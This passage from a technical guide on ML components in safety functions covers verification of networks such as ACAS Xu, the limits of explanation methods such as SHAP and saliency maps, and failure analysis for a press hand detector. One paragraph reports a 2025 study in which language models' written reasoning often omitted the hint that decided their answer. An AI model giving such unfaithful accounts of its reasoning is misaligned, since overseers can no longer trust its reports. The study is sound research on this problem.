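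A separate timer can put the machine into a safe state whenever the result is late. Where stopping is safe, this may make a model with variable running time acceptable, though it will cause some unnecessary stops. An algorithm type with no upper limit on its running time is unsuitable where stopping is dangerous, as in an aircraft.

### Seven types compared

The assessments in this table are typical of each type. A particular model can do better or worse.

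| Type | Is learning needed? | Task and data it suits | Fixed in service? | Checkable over all operating conditions? | Bounded time and memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Often not, as engineers may know the weights from physics | A few measurements with proportional effects | Yes, unless someone adds updating | Yes: the sign of each weight shows where the output is highest and lowest | Yes: one multiplication per input |
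| Small decision tree | Sometimes not, as an engineer might write the same rules | Thresholds on a few measurements | Yes | Yes: a person or program can check each branch | Yes: the depth sets the limit |
| Tree ensemble (many trees that vote or add up) | Usually, as nobody would write hundreds of trees | Tables of measurements that interact | Yes | Partly: combinations of branches multiply quickly | Yes: number of trees times depth |
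| Gaussian process (interpolates between stored measurements and estimates its own uncertainty) | Usually, where no formula exists | Smooth relationships, few inputs, limited data | Only if nobody adds measurements | Partly, with few inputs; the uncertainty estimate relies on assumed smoothness | Yes, if the number of stored points is fixed |
| Convolutional network (applies the same small filters across an image) | Usually, for recognising varied objects | Images and similar grids | Yes, once training ends | Rarely: mostly for small regions or a few varying factors | Yes for the network; later processing may vary |
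| Reinforcement-learned controller | Sometimes not, as conventional control may suffice | Sequences of decisions, with a good simulator | Only if training stops before use | Sometimes, with few state variables and a model of the plant | Usually, if the controller is a fixed network |
| Large pretrained model | Rarely for a narrow safety function | Varied language or images, with little data for the task | Only if parameters, instructions and reference material are all frozen | No: both the model and its range of inputs are too large | One pass is bounded; generated text needs a limit |

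The column on checking separates the types most, and it is also where the name of a type is the poorest guide.

### Why the parameters matter more than the name

Clause 8.1.2 of TR 5469 separates a model's structure from its parameters. The structure contains little knowledge about the application. ISO and IEC compare it to a software library or a compiler, and existing functional safety methods can often handle it in the same way. Most of the application knowledge is in the parameters, so the clause focuses on how developers obtained them and whether anyone can analyse them.

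A model can be in class I if engineers set its parameters by hand, or if they analyse and verify learned parameters afterwards. Suppose a linear model of bearing failure learns one weight each for temperature, vibration and load. An engineer can check that each weight has the right sign and a plausible size, compare the weights with established knowledge about bearings, and then freeze them. The clause also describes a longer route, in which engineers extract what the model has learned, add it to general engineering knowledge, and use that knowledge to develop something else. The original model then need not be the one in service.

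When the parameters are too complex to analyse, ISO and IEC call for "different approaches" to assessing risk reduction and describe the problem as a major challenge.

Models of the same type can therefore fall into different classes. TR 5469 notes that decision trees, traditionally considered explainable, quickly become too complex to understand in real applications. A tree with eight branches might qualify for class I, but one with 50,000 probably would not. Neural networks vary even more in size. The aircraft networks in the next section have about 13,000 parameters each, whereas the image classifier VGGNet-16 has 138 million, roughly ten thousand times as many.

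### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed the advice for a very large number of situations in advance and stored it in a lookup table. The table took up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it. Each network has 13,000 parameters of four bytes each, so together they need about 2.4 megabytes.

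This case is unusual by the IET's test because the desired behaviour was defined exactly, at least at every point in the table, and the developers used learning to compress the table. They could also compare the networks' outputs with the table, a reference that most machine-learning projects lack. Between the table's points, however, they needed another way to find out what the networks would do.

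Each network receives five numbers describing the two aircraft, such as their distance apart and their speeds. It returns a score for each of five options, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right, and the system chooses the option with the lowest score. The network has 300 units in six layers between input and output. Each unit computes a weighted sum and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU.

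In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that could prove statements about such networks. They wrote ten properties, each with a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. One is that if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Reluplex searched for an input in the range that broke the condition. If it found one, the developers had a failure to study. If it showed that none existed, the property held for every input in the range. Testing could not establish this, because the range contains too many combinations to try.

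Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that these checks originally took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. They set the same problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, making 186 checks. Three programs settled every one, finding that the property held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

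Proving all ten properties would still leave gaps. They are a partial specification, so a network could satisfy all of them and still give poor advice in a situation that none covers. Each property also concerns a single decision, so to show that two aircraft stay apart, engineers have to analyse the network together with the movement of the aircraft over time, which is a harder problem.

### Why exact checking is hard

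If it were fixed which of the 300 units were active and which returned zero, the network would become a linear formula, and a standard technique could settle the property quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most cannot occur within a given input range, and the verifier must rule them out without checking each one.

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. A violation is quick to confirm once found, but finding one, or showing that none exists, is as hard as a large family of problems for which no known method is fast in every case.

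The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The task in 3-SAT is to find true and false values that satisfy every clause in a list, with clauses such as "A or B or not C". In a simple version of the translation, true is 1, false is 0, and one ReLU unit computes C − A − B. It returns 1 when A and B are false and C is true, the only combination that breaks the clause, and 0 otherwise. With one such unit for each clause, the outputs sum to zero exactly when every clause holds. Further units detect inputs between 0 and 1. A fast, exact verifier for all ReLU networks could therefore be used to solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

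This result concerns the worst case, and some networks can still be checked, as ACAS Xu shows. But a developer cannot assume that a check will finish, and has to try it on the trained model.

Most current verifiers avoid listing every combination by calculating outer limits for each unit and passing them forward through the layers. Suppose two units both return an input x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but a verifier that treats the units separately can only show that it lies between −1 and 1. The verifier can prove that the result stays below 0.6 by splitting the range of x at 0.5, because the units differ by at most 0.5 within each half.

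Splitting the input ranges works well when a network has few inputs. Halving each of five ranges once produces 32 pieces, but doing the same for the 3,072 values of a small colour image produces 2³⁰⁷², far too many to examine. For networks with that many inputs, verifiers usually split by the state of individual units instead, which brings back the original difficulty.

### What verifiers can handle

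The yearly competition runs the verifiers on hardware of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams submitted programs in 2025 and that there were 25 sets of problems. In 2026, 13 programs were ranked and there were 30 sets. A program called α,β-CROWN won overall in both years, and in 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The results below are the best achieved by any program in 2026.

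| Network | Parameters | Varying inputs | What the verifier had to settle | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control systems with a learned safety certificate | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Whether the certificate keeps the system safe from every state in a bounded space | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ten properties over ranges of inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Whether estimates stay within limits or move in the right direction | 62 of 62 |
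| Image generator with a distance estimator | 500,000–68 million | 5 | Whether the estimated distance matches the requested one | 20 of 21 |
| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Whether the class stays the same close to one image | 160 of 200 |

The number of parameters does not predict well whether a network can be verified. The generator networks have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary. The image classifiers are much smaller, yet verifiers left a fifth of the problems unsolved, partly because the α,β-CROWN team, which supplied these problems, had removed images that a basic method could already handle. Only the control systems in the first row come close to being checked over all operating conditions. The last row covers small neighbourhoods of single images, and that kind of guarantee belongs under resilience.

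VGGNet-16, with 138 million parameters, was the largest network in 2026. It was already among the 2025 problems, so the maximum size did not change between the two years. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems alter a single pixel. The vision transformers, which share a basic design with large language models, had at most 76,000 parameters because their developers had reduced the layers to make verification feasible. Large pretrained models have billions of parameters, far more than any of these networks.

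Training and design also affect how easy a network is to check. Relusplitter, a program supplied by one team in the 2026 competition, rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify. Conversely, some training methods aim to make later proofs easier, but some checks still take too long. In tests on six image classifiers trained for provable robustness, Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of 60,000 checks were unfinished after 1,000 seconds, with a rate of 14% for one network. Training for robustness also reduced accuracy, and the best classifier identified about 85% of ordinary test images correctly.

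Some methods make a large model feasible to verify, but they change what the proof covers. For a camera that guides a taxiing aircraft, researchers placed an image generator in front of the controller, so that the input was four numbers describing the aircraft's position and surroundings instead of thousands of pixels. Nine programs settled all 60 problems. The proofs hold for the images that the generator can produce, but they don't establish that those images resemble what a real camera sees on a wet evening. One set of language problems uses a pretrained model to turn sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and verifies only the small classifier that follows. A press builder could use either method for hand detection, but would need other evidence for the part that the proof doesn't cover.

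Assessors also need a reason to trust the verifier. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported results from the program in fourth place and one from the winner. A false proof is more serious than a false alarm because it could let a dangerous model into service. One entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds if sampling and searching find no violations, which its developer acknowledges is not a proof. The program in second place, Vibecheck, was written largely by an AI coding assistant over two months. It had no incorrect results on the list, but the usual questions about a safety tool's pedigree would be hard to answer. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would reduce the need to trust any of these tools.

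Rounding is a further weakness, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers, whereas a processor rounds at every step and the order of the calculations can slightly change the result. In 2026 the organisers fixed the software version and tightened the rules for accepting violations, but they concede that results very close to a boundary can still depend on the implementation. A developer who relies on a proof should leave a margin larger than the possible rounding error and confirm that the deployed model is the one the verifier checked.

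### Whether simpler types are safer

A simple model that fits the task badly fails more often, so simplicity alone doesn't make a model suitable, although engineers often prefer simple models for safety functions and the table above seems to support them. If a small tree misses one hand in five and a convolutional network misses one in a thousand, the tree's readability does not protect the operator from the extra misses.

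Defenders of simple models reply that these models' failures can be found and bounded. Suppose a small decision tree stops a motor when the temperature exceeds 90 °C, or when it exceeds 80 °C and vibration is high. The tree misses dangerous states between 70 and 80 °C with extreme vibration, which make up 5% of demands. Ignoring the rest of the safety chain, this failure rate is within the SIL 1 band and too high for SIL 2. A neural network misses 0.5% of demands in tests, which would fit SIL 2 if the tests represent real operation. But engineers can see the tree's weak region from its branches and cover it with a fixed limit on vibration, while the network's remaining errors could be anywhere.

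The reply holds only if the inputs are quantities that mean something to an engineer and somebody knows which states are dangerous. Both conditions are met for the motor, but neither is met for the press camera. A small tree that compares the brightness of individual pixels is readable, but nobody can list the combinations of pixels that make up a hand, so nobody can work out which hands the tree misses. The tree would have a high failure rate because it fits the task poorly, and its readability would not compensate for that.

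Where the conditions hold, more complex types can benefit too. The ACAS Xu networks are hard to read, yet verifiers can search whole ranges of their five inputs for violations. A forest of several hundred deep trees on the same inputs might be harder to check, even though each tree is of a supposedly simpler type. Repairs can also eliminate a simple type's advantage, since every rule added to cover a weak region makes a tree larger.

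It is therefore sensible to choose the simplest among the models that meet the required failure rate. For a function with a few physical inputs, a developer who chooses a large model should have to show what a small one got wrong. For recognition from images, a small model will usually perform too poorly, and deciding whether the function should depend on recognition at all is harder than choosing a model.

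## Can the output be explained?

A developer with a readable model can partly answer the IET's second screening question, "Is it possible to explain its output?", but a press builder who needs a network to recognise hands will not have a readable model. Developers in that position can use separate methods to calculate explanations. How far those explanations support a safety integrity level depends on what they cover, who needs them and whether they are correct.

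### Explainability, transparency and predictability

ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the international vocabulary of AI, separately defines three properties that people often confuse. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the committee behind the vocabulary, reproduces the definitions. Explainability means that the system can express the important factors behind a result in a way people can understand. According to a note, an explanation answers "Why?" without arguing that the action was the best one. Transparency means that appropriate information about the system, such as its limitations, design choices and data sources, is available to the people concerned. Predictability means that those people can make reliable assumptions about the output.

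A component can have one of these properties without the others. If the press builder published every parameter and training image of the hand-detection model, the model would be transparent, but an engineer might still be unable to work out why it missed a particular hand. ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes that developers can often reach a desirable level of explainability without much transparency, and that too much information can confuse people.

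Of the three, predictability is the closest to what an integrity level requires, because a limit on dangerous failures is a prediction about behaviour. An operator who has watched a press stop thousands of times can predict that it will stop again without knowing why it stops. Conversely, an engineer may be able to explain an error that nobody predicted.

A newer ISO/IEC technical specification, TS 6254, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), defines explainability as the property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour. A developer who answers yes to the IET's question therefore also needs to name the audience.

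The March 2025 draft of that ISO/IEC specification distinguishes a rationale, which identifies what affected the decision, from a justification, which is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the model used it. For example, "The image contains five fingers" would justify stopping the press even if the model had reacted to a dark sleeve. The draft allows an explanation to be based on either one, but an assessor needs the rationale, because a model that reacts to sleeves will miss a bare arm.

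### General behaviour and single outputs

The IET's consideration (b) is about explaining a model's general behaviour, which researchers call a global explanation. Consideration (c) is about explaining a single output, which they call a local explanation. Global explanations matter more for a claim about an integrity level, because the claim covers every demand the function will face. Local explanations help trace individual errors, but a collection of them can leave out the conditions in which the model fails.

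Some models need no separate explanation. In the bearing model from the previous section, the weights for temperature, vibration and load are a global explanation, and multiplying each weight by the current reading gives a local one. For other models, developers use post-hoc methods, which analyse the model after training. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) sorts these methods into four groups.

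- Approximation: a simpler model imitates the original, either everywhere or near one input. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple model around a single input.
- Examples: the method finds training cases that strongly influenced the model, or a small change to the input that would have altered the output.
- Feature relevance: the method scores each input by its influence on the output. SHAP belongs here.
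- Visualisation: a graph shows how the output changes as an input varies.

All of these add a calculation with assumptions of its own, so the explanation can be wrong even when the model is right.

### How SHAP divides an output

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. The inputs are the players and the model's output is the gain. An input's share is the average change in the output when that input is added, over every order in which the inputs could be added.

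Suppose a model scores the risk of bearing failure from temperature and vibration, as follows.

| Temperature | Vibration | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 10 |
| High | Normal | 30 |
| Normal | High | 20 |
| High | High | 60 |

For a bearing with both readings high, SHAP divides the 50-point increase from 10 to 60 between temperature and vibration. Temperature adds 20 points if it is included first and 40 if it is included second, so its share is the average, 30. Vibration adds 10 points if it is included first and 30 if it is included second, so its share is 20.

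For n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i, where |S| is the number of inputs in the set and v(S) is the score when only those inputs have their actual values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Twenty inputs produce more than a million sets, so most software uses a faster method. KernelSHAP works with any model and estimates the shares by fitting a weighted linear model. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate them efficiently.

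The developer also has to choose a value for an absent input. The example uses the input's normal value, but in practice the software usually averages over a sample of past readings. A different sample can give different shares, and mixing readings from different occasions can create combinations that never occur in a real machine.

Even correct SHAP shares are easy to misread. Cooling the bearing would lower the score by 40 points, from 60 to 20, but an engineer who sees 30 points next to temperature may expect a drop of 30. High temperature and high vibration together add 20 points that neither adds alone. SHAP splits those 20 points equally between the two, and the shares don't show that the points come from a combination.

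### How saliency maps are computed

For image models, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influence the output. The simplest kind uses gradients. For each pixel, the software calculates how much the model's score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. If an increase of 0.01 in brightness raises the "hand" score by 0.03, the gradient for that pixel is 3. The same backward calculation used in training gives the gradients for all pixels in one pass.

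A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an input, which may not explain the output. Suppose the score is the sum of a finger signal and a palm signal, capped at 1, and both signals are at 1. Weakening either one slightly leaves the score at the cap, so both gradients are zero, even though the score comes entirely from the two signals. Jia and colleagues mention this problem, called saturation, as a reason researchers developed other methods.

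One of these, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradients as the image fades in from black. In the capped example, each signal has a gradient of 1 until the image is halfway in and 0 after that, so each signal gets 0.5 and the two add up to the score. Grad-CAM uses the last layers of a convolutional network to produce a coarser map. RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes, so it works without access to the model's internals.

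These maps all show where the influential pixels are. If the highlighted area covers a gloved hand, the engineer still has to guess whether the model responded to the fingers, the colour of the glove or the edge of the cuff.

### Who uses an explanation

In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) list eight groups who may want an explanation, including regulators, insurers and courts. They recommend choosing a method according to what each group wants to do with the explanation, its scope (local or global), and whether it comes before, during or after the output. Four users matter most for a safety function.

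| User | What they need to know | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Has the model learned the right thing? | Global and local, before release |
| Assessor | Does the evidence support the claim for this element? | Mainly global, before approval |
| Operator | Should I act on this output or override it? | Local, while the machine is running |
| Accident investigator | What led to the failure? | Local, after the event |

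Operators have the least time to use an explanation. A press, for example, has to stop before anyone could read why. In slower systems, a missing explanation can cause an accident. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who doesn't know about black ice, cannot see why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over. The message "ice detected" would have been enough explanation. Such a message fits the IET's advice that warnings should require minimal understanding of how the AI processes data.

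An investigator can only use an explanation method if the system recorded the input that led to the failure. McDermid and colleagues point out that these methods can show assessors that a model gives a feature a large weight, but do not give them a good reason for it. That reason comes from decisions people made during development. If the hand detector ignores gloves because nobody photographed any, the developers have to explain why the photographs are missing, because a saliency map cannot.

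### Whether a high level requires explanation

The case for making explanation a condition of a high integrity level has three premises.

1. A high level requires justified confidence in how the component behaves.
2. Justified confidence requires understanding of the component.
3. Explanations provide that understanding.

Even if all three are true, they only show that explanations provide something a high safety integrity level needs. Rejecting a component because nobody can explain it would also require showing that engineers can't understand it any other way. Being able to explain a component isn't enough reason to accept it either, because engineers can understand a component very well and know that it fails too often.

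The first premise is correct for the safety function as a whole, but the confidence doesn't always have to come from the learned component. If a fixed limit in ordinary software blocks every dangerous output, the developer needs high confidence in the limit and much less in the model.

The second premise is weaker, because testing can provide confidence without understanding. The philosopher Alex London made this case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades because they had evidence that it worked, although nobody knew how. Mathematical proof can also provide confidence, as it did for the ACAS Xu networks, which remain hard to interpret.

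Test results apply only to conditions like those in the test. Someone has to judge whether the machine will meet the same conditions in service, and knowing what the model relies on helps them do so. A model for predicting pneumonia deaths is the standard example.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project in which researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, scoring 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted model. The score is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor.

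One team decided against using a neural network to predict pneumonia patients' risk of dying after a separate program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers that risk. Patients with asthma did die less often than average, because they usually went straight to intensive care and received extra treatment. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have taken that treatment away. The neural network might have learned the same pattern, and others like it, without anyone being able to see them.

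Accuracy tests would not have revealed this fault. The test patients came from the same hospitals and received the same treatment as the training patients, so a model that rated asthma as protective scored better for it. Finding the fault required a readable rule and doctors who knew it was dangerous. A press model could have a similar fault if every training image of a hand also showed a dark sleeve. Test images from the same factory would not reveal the fault until people rolled up their sleeves in summer.

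In the 2015 work, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on records of 14,199 patients. The model adds up one curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs. The asthma effect appeared again, as did similar effects for heart disease and chest pain. Experts could correct such a term by hand without retraining the whole model. On the accuracy measure above, the model scored 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

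The case supports a narrower version of the second premise. If the tests represent service conditions, developers can be confident in an algorithm they don't understand, but without understanding it they may not notice when the tests are unrepresentative.

### Clear explanations that are wrong

The third premise fails whenever an explanation doesn't match what the model does. Researchers call this match the explanation's faithfulness. In TR 5469, ISO and IEC warn that a system's explanation of its decisions can be clear and coherent but still inaccurate or incomplete. They also warn that an explanation taken from the middle layers of a network is not enough to justify safe behaviour, because unexplained processing in other layers can invalidate it.

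In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A faithful map should change completely, because the network no longer recognises anything. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps after the upper layers had become random. Some maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no learning. An engineer could mistake such a map for evidence that the network had found the outline of a hand.

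Alexander Binder and colleagues criticised the test in 2023, arguing that some signals survive the randomisation, so even a good map may change less than expected, and the size of the change is a poor way to rank methods. But a map that stays the same when the network becomes random is still poor evidence of what the network learned.

A more recent experiment compared explanations of a driving model's failures with known causes. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, added seven kinds of disturbance, such as fog, rain, motion blur and changed brightness, to 1,996 real driving clips, so they knew which one was present. They then used SHAP to rank the inputs in cases of silent failure, where the model went wrong without warning. The active disturbance ranked among the top five inputs in 52.9% of these cases. In one case, changed brightness caused the failure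 but ranked eighth, below features describing the path and the scene.

This result may understate how well SHAP works. The researchers applied it to a secondary model that predicted how far the vehicle's path would deviate, and that model accounted for only about 12% of the variation in new data. SHAP can divide a weak model's output correctly among its inputs and still miss the cause of a failure. Either way, an accident investigator would find the cause missing from the top of the list in nearly half of the cases.

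Priyadershi and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, argue that SHAP has the wrong form for some safety work. They derived 19 criteria from four safety publications, including ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. Some criteria require a chain from cause to effect, which SHAP's ranked list cannot provide, however accurate it is. SHAP satisfied four criteria, partly satisfied six and failed nine. Causal graphs, which link inputs to effects with arrows, satisfied 16 and failed none.

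These scores assume that "cause" in the standards has a strict statistical meaning, and the researchers accept that other readings would be more favourable to other methods. The scores also measure only the form of the output, so a causal graph with every arrow wrong would score the same as a correct one. In the driving experiment, the causal graph connected only three of the seven disturbances to changes in the vehicle's path. A plain comparison of clean and disturbed clips, without any explanation method, found an effect for all seven.

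Written explanations have similar problems. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave language models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the text, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, their written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models date from early 2025 and the questions weren't about machinery, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the experiment shows that fluent reasoning can leave out the factor that decided the answer, which is a reason to test any component that gives written reasons for its actions.

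### Rudin's case for readable models

Because of such problems, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build readable models for these decisions instead of trying to explain unreadable ones.

The first objection is that an explanation may not be faithful to the model. An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs. One that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user usually can't tell which cases those are. The objection is strong for a safety function because the dangerous inputs are rare and could all be in that 10%.

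The second is that readable models are often as accurate as unreadable ones, or nearly so, at least where the inputs are meaningful quantities. In Rudin's example from criminal justice, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system. Many models can fit the same data almost equally well, so she considers it likely that at least one of them is readable. The pneumonia results also support the claim about accuracy.

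Jia and colleagues caution that even supposedly readable models become hard to interpret when they have too many inputs or inputs of very different kinds. TR 5469's warning about decision trees, mentioned in the previous section, is an example. A full tree with 20 levels has more than a million end points. An engineer can explain any one output by following at most 20 comparisons, but nobody can review a million branches, so the tree has good local explanations but no usable global one. TR 5469 suggests tools that search for a smaller tree, or condense an ensemble into one, so that experts can review the result. The developer then has to show that the smaller tree is accurate enough, and should install that tree rather than use it to explain the larger model.

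For images, Rudin's group and others have built networks that compare parts of a new picture with stored examples and report which ones matched. These networks give more information than a saliency map, but a network still computes the similarity, so an engineer may not know why the model scores a glove as similar to a tool handle. Rudin's argument about accuracy is also harder to apply when the inputs are pixels.

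Readability may not help people catch mistakes either. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with 3,800 participants in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model that used either two or eight inputs and whose workings were either visible or hidden. Those who could see the workings of a two-input model were better at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to process. The participants weren't safety engineers and had far less time than an assessor would, so the result applies more to operators than to developers.

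Rudin's advice seems right for functions with a few physical inputs. Developers will probably keep using post-hoc explanations for image recognition, and they should test whether each one is accurate.

### What an answer adds to a SIL claim

Explanations are most useful for finding systematic faults, because they can help developers decide where in the data or design to look. If a saliency map highlights sleeves, the developer can photograph bare arms, measure how many the model misses, and retrain it if necessary. The map doesn't have to be right every time, because the new photographs test whether the model depends on sleeves. A method that identifies the cause in half of cases may therefore be worth using in development, although it would be poor evidence for an assessor.

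The second use is in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Jia and colleagues built part of a safety case for a model that advises when to take patients off a ventilator. They argue that where nobody has written exact requirements, explanations let clinicians check directly that the predictions rest on valid clinical factors. They conclude that explanations are valuable evidence but cannot establish safety by themselves. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes a larger role for explainability, as a routine part of the health service's clinical-safety process and a "core safety function".

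None of these explanations gives a failure rate. SHAP values are in the units of the model's output, and a saliency map has no scale that converts to dangerous failures per hour or per demand. Two hand detectors could have equally convincing maps while one misses ten times as many hands as the other. An explanation can affect the estimated rate indirectly, for example by revealing that the test set has no images of bare arms, but the developer then has to collect those images and measure the rate again.

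A developer who answers yes should state who the explanation is for, whether it is global or local, and how they tested it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommends considering whether there is enough information and whether that information is understandable to the intended recipient, correct, complete, reproducible and adequate for the confidence required. A developer can test correctness by planting a fault. For example, they could train a copy of the press model on images in which every hand wears a red glove, confirm that the copy misses bare hands, and then see whether engineers who don't know about the gloves can find the fault from the explanations. The proportion of planted faults the engineers find is a better measure of the explanation method than how convincing its pictures look.

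If the output can't be explained, the consequences depend on the required safety integrity level and the other evidence. The lack of explanation may be acceptable for a SIL 1 function that acts on demand, with representative tests and a fixed limit outside the model. At higher levels, the permitted failures are too rare for ordinary testing to find many of them, so explanation is one of the few ways to look for faults in advance. A proof covering all the operating conditions could make up for its absence, but nobody has one for the press camera. In that case, the lack of explanation is a good reason to keep the model out of the safety function or to build protection around it.

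## Does it support failure identification?

Someone has to find an error before explanations can help developers trace it. The IET's question about failure identification covers three tasks: finding weaknesses before use, detecting errors during operation, and working out the cause after an incident. An algorithm can suit one task but not another. For example, a small decision tree is easy to inspect for weaknesses but gives no warning when an input is unlike its training data.

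### Wrong answers without a fault signal

Protective hardware usually includes diagnostics, which are automatic checks for faults during operation. For example, a controller writes a known pattern to memory and reads it back. If a sensor should always deliver between 4 and 20 milliamps, a current of zero reveals a broken wire. These checks work because the designer knows in advance what a healthy part does.

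If the press model reports "no hand" for a gloved hand, all such checks pass because the camera works, the memory is intact, and the processor correctly computes what the trained parameters specify. Only the output is wrong, and checking it would require knowing whether a hand is there, which is what the model is meant to determine.

The model's confidence may not reveal the problem either. A typical classifier scores each possible answer, then converts the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax. If "no hand" scores 7 and "hand" scores 2, softmax gives "no hand" e⁷ / (e⁷ + e²), or 99.3%. The percentages always add up to 100, so an image unlike anything in the training data still gets an answer, often a confident one. ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that classifiers often fail silently in this way.

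A safety analysis should therefore list these errors separately from hardware failures. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does so in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a failure. For a sign detector that feeds a proximity alert, the tree lists missed signs, false detections and random hardware failures separately. A self-test of the processor would help only with the hardware failures.

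### Failure analysis before use

Developers of ordinary safety software find most faults through testing and through verification, which compares each stage of the design with the one before. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) calculated what share of the methods in ISO 26262 still apply to machine learning, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification and testing methods apply, if people can read the implementation. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 97% of the testing methods apply but only 26% of the verification methods. A hand-detection network has neither a full specification nor a readable implementation, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods can apply.

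Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) depends less on a specification. Engineers list the ways each part could fail, work out the effects, and decide how to prevent or detect each failure. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization recommends FMEA in its machine learning handbook, ECSS (2024), partly because engineers can do much of the analysis without knowing how the model works inside. The table applies the handbook's failure modes to the press.

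| Failure mode | Example | Effect | Possible detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function not performed | The software crashes and returns no result | The press runs unprotected | A timer stops the press |
| Function performed wrongly | The model reports "no hand" for a gloved hand | The press closes on the hand | None among ordinary diagnostics |
| Function performed at the wrong time | The result arrives late | The press stops too late | A timer |
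| Too little input | The camera drops frames | A fast hand passes between frames | A frame counter |
| Incorrect input value | Oil on the lens blurs the image | The model may miss the hand | A sharpness check, in some cases |
| Input out of range | A reading exceeds the sensor's maximum | The output is unpredictable | A range check |
| Wrong data type | The camera sends brightness as 0–255 to a model that expects 0–1 | The output is meaningless | A test image at start-up |

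Conventional checks handle most of these rows. The difficulty is mostly in "function performed wrongly", which covers every recognition error, whether caused by gloves, bare arms, glare or something else. To be useful, the analysis has to split that row into conditions that someone can photograph and test. TR 5469 suggests guide words for finding failure modes and mentions a variant of FMEA designed for classifiers.

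Many of those conditions originate in training, and the two documents disagree about whether to analyse it. ECSS assumes that training has no safety-relevant aspects and treats the finished model as the smallest unit to analyse, although the handbook covers data quality elsewhere. TR 5469 recommends applying FMEA to the training process as well, to find sources of bias and limitation. This approach is better for learned components because an analysis that starts with the finished model cannot trace an error back to a failure of data collection, such as the missing glove photographs.

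TR 5469 gives little detail on how to identify failures. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, provides a template with eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from service. Most of the team works for the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, and Seifert works for TÜV Rheinland. The rows below adapt some of the template's entries to the press.

| Step | Failure | Consequence for the press | Control |
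|---|---|---|---|
| Request data | The request doesn't specify seasons | All the images show winter sleeves | State the required seasons and clothing |
| Ingest data | Camera and press clocks disagree | Labels belong to the wrong images | Synchronise and check timestamps |
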